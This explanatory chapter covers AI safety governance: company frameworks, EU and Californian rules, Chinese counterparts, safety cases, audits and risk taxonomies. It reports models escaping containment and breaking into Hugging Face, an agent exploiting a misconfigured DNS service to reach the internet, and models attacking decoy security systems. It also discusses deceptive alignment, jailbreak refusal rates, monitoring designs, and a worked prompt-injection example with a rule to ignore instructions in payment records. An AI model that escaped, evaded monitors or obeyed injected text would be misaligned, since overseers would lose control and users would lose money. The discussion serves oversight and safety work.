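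In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for Sol. This is a clear improvement, but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate. By the same calculation as for the nerve agent requests, an attacker who could keep trying would have a better than even chance of getting at least one request through in eight attempts. OpenAI therefore also relied on filters, checks on high-risk accounts and limits on who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

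OpenAI also had to guard against the model itself. Earlier that summer, during an internal cyber test with reduced safeguards, other OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any framework that chooses safeguards by capability faces this problem, because staff have to guess how dangerous a model is before they can test it safely.

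OpenAI then added imitation security systems to some of the hardest tasks from that test, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. The results are encouraging, but a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes tighter isolation and a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

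The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. It then approved Astra's safeguards before publishing a new framework. The delays were expensive, but OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had one waiting for release, which is when a company has the most reason to find its safeguards adequate.

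### How public rules took up the model

Governments first asked companies to make the same kind of promise. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds and publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

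The commitments have no enforcement mechanism. Before the Paris meeting, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report that pointed to its Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, compares the policies companies have published. It found accountability measures in 12 companies' policies but conditions for halting development in only eight. Anthropic was one of the eight, but its 2026 policy allows it to proceed partly because competitors would, which is in tension with what it signed in Seoul.

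The European Union made this approach a way to comply with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Companies that sign must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They define risk tiers, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office.

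Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must show compliance another way. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the AI Office could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow their own framework for catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new model before releasing it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can change its thresholds, but it must publish material changes and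 give its reasons.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The two documents share much of their wording, and the new framework's middle and top tiers for biological weapons match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. But the new framework covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

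It also brings back manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no tiers for it, arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The law has therefore widened the list of risks but has not yet produced a measurable threshold for manipulation. In both jurisdictions, the company still writes the thresholds.

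### Chinese counterparts

The closest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks a danger developers should not accept.

The lines create three zones. In the green zone, developers can release a model with ordinary precautions and monitoring. In the yellow zone, they should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it. In the red zone, they should stop deployment, development or both. Assessors look at the setting and the possible attacker as well as the model's ability, because the same skill at writing attack code is more dangerous in an agent connected to a company's network than in an isolated chatbot.

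Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines and published a technical report the same month. No model reached a red zone.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication; strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
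| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models |

Most models were yellow for persuasion, a risk that OpenAI had dropped three months before. The biological result is ambiguous in the same way as the novice trial, because the testers had not shown that the models were dangerous but could not rule it out. The cyber result quickly became outdated. OpenAI rated Astra Critical only 14 months later, although it used different tests and a different threshold.

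The framework is non-binding advice to developers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own safety commitments, organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, and a revised version followed in July 2025. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about risks and support safety research.

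The 2024 text of these promises covered much of the same ground as the Seoul commitments, but it did not ask companies to define a level of danger at which they would stop. A signatory could run a thorough red-team exercise, discover that its model helped novices make weapons and still have no agreed rule for what to do next.

### What happens to everyday harms

Critics say that a framework focused on catastrophes neglects the harms people are most likely to suffer. The bank's chatbot could misstate fees, serve recent immigrants badly and send customers' money to thieves without coming near any of these thresholds. Such a framework can also miss slow harms. If AI gradually made people trust each other less, the damage might be enormous, but it would be hard to trace to one model, and OpenAI's criteria give priority to sudden or irreversible events.

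The companies reply that these frameworks are only one part of their safety work. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, and it sets a high threshold for including risks in its framework so that the worst ones get enough attention. A single list that covers both rude answers and pandemics can obscure the risk of a pandemic, as the Chinese standard's overall score shows.

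Treating these risks separately is reasonable, but the separate policies have weaker procedures. When OpenAI moved persuasion elsewhere, it was no longer covered by a process with thresholds, formal reports and board oversight. The bank can't rely on its supplier's catastrophe framework to ensure accurate fees or fair service, and would need another instrument, such as the Fraunhofer catalogue. Some protections do carry over, since the monitoring that OpenAI built to stop Astra from attacking computer systems could also stop an agent from making an unauthorised payment.

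### Companies that move their own thresholds

A second objection is that the companies choose the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results, and can change the rules when a model gets close to a threshold. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and gave up its firmest promise in the first of them. OpenAI dropped a risk from its framework, added a clause about competitors and approved its first Critical model before finishing the rules for such models.

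The people who apply the rules can change too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

But some revisions are sensible. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly which tests would matter in 2026, and a company that could never change its framework would have to keep using tests that no longer suited its models. OpenAI, for example, made its monitoring rules much stricter after the Hugging Face breach. GovAI also argues that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't meet. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own.

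A promise that a company might weaken under competitive pressure was weak protection from the start. A threshold matters most when stopping would be expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest motive to rewrite it if it can. OpenAI's conditions for matching a competitor offer some protection, because the company would have to announce the change and stay safer than its competitor. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had increased.

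Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that self-regulation is not enough. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether those justifications are adequate. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to test models before release. SB 53 and the European code add some outside enforcement, since a company that ignores its published framework now risks legal penalties. Neither would stop a company from openly adopting a weaker threshold and then meeting it, although the AI Office could challenge a threshold that fell short of the AI Act.

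OpenAI has since begun to ask for more than a threshold decision. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needed one review before it moved from research to staff use and another before release.

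## Frameworks that start from the argument for safety

Before OpenAI released Astra, its staff had many test results, but the company's framework gave no rule for turning them into a decision. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries, by contrast, first write down the claim they have to defend, such as "this reactor is safe enough to restart", and identify the person they have to convince, who is usually a regulator. They then decide what evidence to collect. On this view, a test score is only evidence, and somebody still has to explain why refusing 91.5 percent of jailbreak requests makes a release acceptable.

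A safety case is a written explanation of why a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties it to a given context, so a safety case for a chatbot that explains fees would not cover the same chatbot once it can move money.

### Building a small safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a common method that separates claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, record or analysis that establishes facts the reader can trust. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, "the chatbot is safe" is a claim, and "the chatbot refused 495 of 500 hostile requests" is evidence. The argument would need to explain why those 500 requests resemble the ones an attacker would send.

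People writing a safety argument start with a top claim and divide it into subclaims until they can support each one directly. They state their assumptions and record the best reasons for doubting each step, called defeaters. A defeater stays open until someone answers it with evidence or changes the system.

Suppose that after the theft the bank tells its model to ignore instructions in payment records, and makes customers confirm every transfer on a separate screen. The bank now wants to convince its regulator that the chatbot can keep the transfer feature. The numbers in this example are invented.

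| Part | The bank's safety case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | When logged-in customers use the chatbot, at most 1 in 2,000 payments with a hostile reference line leads to a stolen transfer |
| Reason for the limit | The bank expects about 2,000 such payments a year and can refund one theft |
| Subclaim A | The model rarely follows an instruction in a reference line |
| Evidence for A | It prepared a transfer in 15 of 1,500 tests (1%) |
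| Subclaim B | Customers rarely confirm a transfer they did not request |
| Evidence for B | In a trial, 6 of 600 customers did so (1%) |
| Argument | A thief needs both failures, so the rates multiply: 1% × 1% = 1 in 10,000 |
| Assumptions | The two failures are independent; thieves write lines like those in the tests; the supplier does not change the model |

There appears to be some margin. Even if both rates are at the upper ends of their 95 percent confidence intervals, about 1.6 and 2.2 percent, their product is only about 1 in 2,800.

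Then a reviewer asks what customers see just before the confirmation screen. In the trial, they saw an unexpected transfer with no explanation. But a thief's reference line could also make the chatbot tell the customer to press "confirm" to see the list of payments. The bank runs a new trial with that message, and 30% of customers confirm. The combined rate is now 1% × 30%, or 3 in 1,000, which is six times the limit. The bank had measured both original rates correctly, but it was wrong to multiply them as if the failures were independent, because the same line of text can cause both.

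The bank can repair the safety case by adding a rule, in ordinary code outside the model, that the chatbot can pay only people whom the customer has already paid through the bank's app. A transfer to a stranger who sends one cent then fails whatever the model does. An evaluator can trace this requirement to particular lines of code, which nobody can do for the model's weights. The chatbot becomes less useful, and a thief whom the customer has paid before could still steal money, but the argument no longer depends much on how the model behaves.

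### The case from aviation and nuclear power

Supporters of safety cases point to industries where testing alone could never provide enough confidence. American and European rules for large airliners require that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule used for the bank's 500 questions, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such a failure to show this by testing, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years.

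Manufacturers therefore argue from the design. In a simplified example, an aircraft has three flight-control computers, and each fails less than once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. Testers can check each computer's failure rate in about 3,000 hours. Most of the remaining work is justifying independence, for example by giving each computer its own power supply and wiring. The bank's first safety case went wrong at this step.

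In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant writes the safety case, because it knows the plant best. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold permission if its inspectors find the argument unconvincing, without having to prove that the plant is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

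AI developers can copy the rule about the burden of proof more easily than the engineering methods. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications and predictable parts. Engineers can work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that might cause it, or forwards from the failure of each part to its effects. But developers discover many of a large AI model's abilities only after training, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request. Claims that parts fail independently are also harder to justify. If the bank used one language model to check another, both might have learned from much the same text, and a single hostile line could fool both.

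### What the 2026 proposals add

Lee and colleagues respond with reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, along with four patterns for problems that are common in AI.

One pattern deals with abilities that testers discover late. Developers start with provisional claims and revise them as testing reveals what the model can do. Another deals with tasks that have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues use the case of a government system for evaluating tenders, where there is no definitive way to check which bid deserved to win. Developers can argue that the system is no worse than the process it replaces. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many of the systems and people used as the baseline were never formally certified.

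A third pattern covers updates. The bank's supplier can change the model without telling the bank, which would immediately undermine subclaim A. Lee and colleagues want developers to link claims to live measurements, so that a change in the system prompts a change in the safety case. The remaining pattern sets out how to justify a decision that depends on a risk threshold. Lee and colleagues also propose software to help developers write safety cases, a tool for regulators or accredited assessors to check them, and a registry of approved versions.

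Feakins and colleagues draw on the history of safety cases in older industries to address two hard subjects: a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but would pursue other aims later. Deceptive alignment is difficult because a passed test may hardly count as evidence. Suppose a safe model passes a behavioural test 99 percent of the time and a deceptive one passes 98 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.01. The developer would learn little from running the test a few more times and would need a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal activity, or an argument that the model could do little harm even if it were deceptive.

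The type of argument also has to change as models improve. Some early templates for AI safety cases were built on the argument that a model was incapable of something, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. This is fairly simple to show for a weak model. OpenAI could no longer show it for Astra, so it had to show that its safeguards would work against determined attackers, which is much harder.

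### OpenAI's safety cases

In its September 2026 guidelines for training, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A Chinese news report on the guidelines by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes three technical subjects that each safety case should cover: how developers keep training from teaching bad behaviour, how they contain the model and how they monitor it. For example, developers should fix training tasks that a model can win by cheating, and keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do.

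By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases in its own work. It reviews both the model and its safeguards before staff use the model and again before release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

The argument for safety differs between these stages. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI relies less on containment and more on alignment tests, monitoring and classifiers that block dangerous requests. Outside organisations test the most capable models before release, and after release OpenAI also investigates suspicious users.

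An incident on 20 September shows how such an argument can fail in part. An agent in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it sent questions to an outside chatbot. It did this by exploiting a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses. The claim about containment was therefore false, but monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to investigate three minutes later, though 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

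OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but people still need time to decide to give the order. A safety case that relied on monitoring would have to include estimates of the whole delay, from the first bad action to the last, and of the harm a model could do in that time.

OpenAI had already adopted a related practice for legal reasons. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For the September training run, a working route to the internet should have been one of those conditions.

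### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to make a persuasive case for releasing it. Aviation has shown the danger of assuming from the start that a system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently worked with the Ministry of Defence on a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed serious design flaws.

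Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson thinks analysts should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

OpenAI's guidelines adopt part of this advice. 卜 reports that someone from another team must write a dissent report on any flaws in the safety case, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and each can veto the training run. Leaders' performance reviews also take safety into account. If staff find a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, they must begin a plan to pause every affected run.

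The dissent report is the best of these remedies, because it gives someone the job of finding what the authors overlooked. The vetoes help most if the reviewers look for different things. If three reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw and work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 87.5 percent. That chance may drop to nearly 50 percent if all three read the same summary and share the same blind spots.

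All these people also work for the company, and dissent depends on their feeling free to disagree. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who fears losing their job is likely to write a milder dissent report.

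### What an outside auditor would see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because some of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors solve a similar problem by examining private accounts and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

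An auditor would look at a company as a whole, including models that only its staff use. Depending on the audit, the company would have to show the auditor:

- the inside of its models and how it trained them
- how it divides its computing power between projects
- records of how its managers made decisions about safety
- its staff, in interviews.

Auditors could use these records to find gaps that no test of the model would reveal. For example, if a company claims that it monitors all its training runs, an auditor could compare the monitoring logs with the records of computing power and look for runs missing from the logs. To protect trade secrets, only part of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a shortened report, while the board and in some cases regulators would get the full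 one.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
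| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

As in the Common Criteria, a higher level does not mean a safer product, so a thorough AAL-2 audit could still produce a damning report. The proposed auditors would also check more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does, covering a company's claims about its models as well as its procedures.

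Most current assessments fall well short of even AAL-1. Outsiders usually work from public information and public products. Those who get more access do so under private contracts that let the developer influence what they study, when they study it and what they publish. Access can change a conclusion. For example, METR lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring because of unpublished examples it saw.

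Audits can also go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident. To protect auditors' independence, they propose standard terms that stop companies from choosing an auditor for leniency, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The audited company would often still pay the auditor, which is a serious weakness. Their proposals for limiting it include other ways of paying auditors and a public-interest body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

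OpenAI has begun something similar. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work on OpenAI's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and assessors can talk to employees. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers.

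Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Even if Apollo assessed that part well, it could still be unable to judge a claim about OpenAI's models in general, so any published conclusion should state its scope clearly.

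A law could settle some of these matters before an audit begins. In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced OpenAI's support for four California bills then awaiting the governor's decision. One of them, SB 813, would create a process for choosing qualified organisations to assess AI risks. Another, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.

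### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a check called a conformity assessment before a "high-risk" system goes on the market or into use. These systems include many that affect access to credit, jobs, education or public benefits. The bank's loan model is high-risk, but its chatbot probably is not. Since August 2026, though, the bank has had to make sure customers know when they are dealing with AI.

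The Act gives the job of checking to different people for different systems.

| High-risk system | Who checks it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including credit, employment and education | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification of faces | The provider, if it has fully followed the relevant standards; otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
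| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require, often a notified body | August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. If the bank developed its loan model itself, it would not need one. It would check its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, and confirm that it had built the model as documented. It would then sign a declaration of conformity. The outside assessor who questioned the bank's small fairness test would be optional.

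The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing detailed standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a system that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers. A provider therefore mainly has to show that it followed the standard, whereas a developer making a safety case has to show why the measures are enough for a particular system. Following a standard is cheaper and makes providers easier to compare. But standards writers can miss a threat, just as the bank's staff missed the reference line, and every provider that follows the standard may then have the same gap.

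Late standards were one reason for postponing the duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 gave providers of the listed systems another 16 months but left their obligations on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In its *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, European Parliament Research expects the law to take full effect in 2028.

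A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system, but not for changes it planned and documented in the original assessment. This exception matters for systems that keep learning in use. If the bank's original assessment had included a plan to retrain its loan model whenever the approval gap exceeded 5 points, the bank could retrain it without a new assessment. No one outside the bank would have to approve the system before launch, though national authorities can later demand the documentation and order corrections.

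## Whether objectives and risk lists can be compared and measured

AI safety frameworks disagree about what to protect, and from what. Two hazards show how far apart they are: a hiring tool that marks down older applicants, and a chatbot that tells a user how to poison somebody without getting caught. In January 2026 CAICT cited a real dispute of the first kind, a class action accusing the American software company Workday of age discrimination after its AI recruiting tools allegedly rejected people over 40 within seconds.

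The table below shows how the main frameworks and two research projects cover both hazards. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from existing lists and sorts them into 24 categories. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns a risk list into tests.

| Framework | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that helps a poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2020 | Objective of fair decisions | Misuse, left mainly to laws and regulators |
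| TC260's voluntary framework | Inherent risk: bias in the model | Application risk: help with chemical weapons |
| China's generative AI standard | Discrimination, but only in what a public service generates | "Endangering health"; no item for weapons |
| NIST | Harmful bias | Weapons information or dangerous content |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Fairness | Mostly missing |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | High-risk use, because it affects employment | Systemic risk, if it involves chemical weapons |
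| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Missing | Covered for weapons that could kill many people |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unfair discrimination | Weapons, toxic content or dangerous capabilities |
| Tong and colleagues | Employment and workplace | Illegal use, science safety or catastrophic risk |

The Fraunhofer catalogue contains little that applies to the poisoner, because a chatbot that gives accurate instructions is arguably working without error. The company frameworks don't cover the hiring tool, and they cover poisoning only on a large scale. The murder of one relative is far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, so the company has to prevent it through its ordinary safeguards.

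Security lists also leave out the hiring tool. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications ranks weaknesses in software built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares this ranking with 6,639 recorded incidents and uses a biased hiring tool as an example of a real harm that is "out of scope". Leaving it out is reasonable for a list of security weaknesses. A gap in one list does little damage if another list covers the hazard and somebody is responsible for using it, but an employer who relies on the model developer's catastrophe framework has no such list.

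### Rival rules for dividing risks

TC260 divides risks mainly by source, which helps show who should fix a problem. A developer can retrain a biased model, and an employer can change how it uses one. Sorting by victim helps a regulator see who has grounds to complain. China's generative AI standard partly does this by separating commercial violations from violations of people's rights. Intent matters for testing because a would-be poisoner will reword a question that the chatbot refuses, whereas a job applicant is not attacking anything. OpenAI sorts by severity, which directs the most expensive safeguards to the worst outcomes.

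Each rule is useful for a different decision, and Slattery and colleagues found that they could not merge the rules into one list, so they made two. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy groups risks by the kind of hazard or harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains.

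The coders classified 70 percent of the risks of unfair discrimination in the reviewed documents as caused by AI, and 76 percent of the risks from weapons and cyberattacks as caused by humans. Part of this difference comes from how the documents were worded. The coders followed the original wording, so they counted a sentence beginning "the model generates" as a risk caused by AI even if its author ultimately blamed the developers. Rewriting the sentence about the hiring tool could therefore change whether its risk is classified as caused by AI or by humans.

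### Why totals from different lists do not compare

OpenAI tracks three risks, NIST's generative AI profile has 12, TC260's first framework had 26, the Chinese standard has 31 and ForesightSafety Bench has 94. These totals are a poor measure of how thorough each framework is. The Chinese standard lists nine kinds of discrimination, compared with one in NIST's profile, but has no item for biological weapons.

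Overlapping categories also make it impossible to add up risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no one adds new safeguards. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

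If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or 85 percent. But Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If most of the 18 categories describe the same few disasters, the overall chance could be little higher than the 21.5 percent that the panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. The ratings can't show which figure is closer to what the experts believe.

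### What the MIT repository covers

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest attempt at a common list. Slattery and colleagues began with a DeepMind taxonomy of six areas of risk from language models. They tried to fit other risks into it, revised the categories when risks did not fit, and added a seventh domain for failures and limitations of AI systems. Their 2025 update listed 1,612 risks from 65 documents, and the journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

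In the 2025 update, the average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most any document covered was 19. TC260's 2024 framework covered 15 and NIST's generative AI profile covered 10. Only 3 percent of documents mentioned the welfare of AI systems, and 5 percent mentioned risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

These figures may be unreliable. The subdomain table places TC260's risks in all seven domains, but the domain table lists only two. The authors appear to have swapped its row with another document's. They also left NIST's box for security vulnerabilities empty, although its profile covers prompt injection. This is probably because coders assigned each risk only to its most relevant subdomain, so a hazard covered by a broader risk may not be counted.

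One person extracted each risk and another classified it. About 13 percent of the risks did not fit any domain. The repository records how often authors mention a risk, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. Toxic content accounts for 8 percent of the entries and competitive races between developers for 1 percent, yet the expert panel put competitive races among the five most severe risks.

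Subdomain labels need checking because their numbering differs between sources. The 2025 update lists weapons and cyberattacks as subdomain 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses the two numbers. Such discrepancies matter more as other work builds on the taxonomy. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have mapped over 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies that include AI risks.

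### Whether two people classify a case alike

A risk list is a poor measuring tool if two careful people put the same case in different categories. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement between two coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. If two coders read the same 100 passages and each finds a risk in half of them, they would agree on about 50 by luck. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

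*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied the 24 categories to public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Pairs of human coders judged whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk with a kappa of 0.43 to 0.72. When they labelled which risks it acknowledged, the average share of labels chosen by both coders, out of all those chosen by either, was between 0.48 and 0.64. So when one coder labels a passage "discrimination", there is a substantial chance that another will choose something else. A language model agreed with the human coders more closely than they agreed with each other, but it could still consistently misread a category.

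Broad categories are easier to apply. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used a language model to sort news reports into the seven domains, and the model's labels came close to human labels, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90. But the seven domains are too broad for many purposes. The hiring tool and a chatbot that swears at customers both count as "discrimination and toxicity", though they need different tests and fixes.

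Coders' training also affects how much they agree. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders classified five AI security incidents and disagreed most about the harm, an area in which two of them had much less background than the third. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, reports acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the system failed.

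Severity is even harder to judge consistently. For *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The raters only had to agree or disagree that a harm was "severe", whereas the Delphi panel had defined levels, such as numbers of deaths, which should help. Still, a framework that assigns safeguards by severity depends on the judgement that people make least consistently.

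### ForesightSafety Bench

Tong and colleagues, mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tried to make a broad risk list measurable with a three-tier benchmark.

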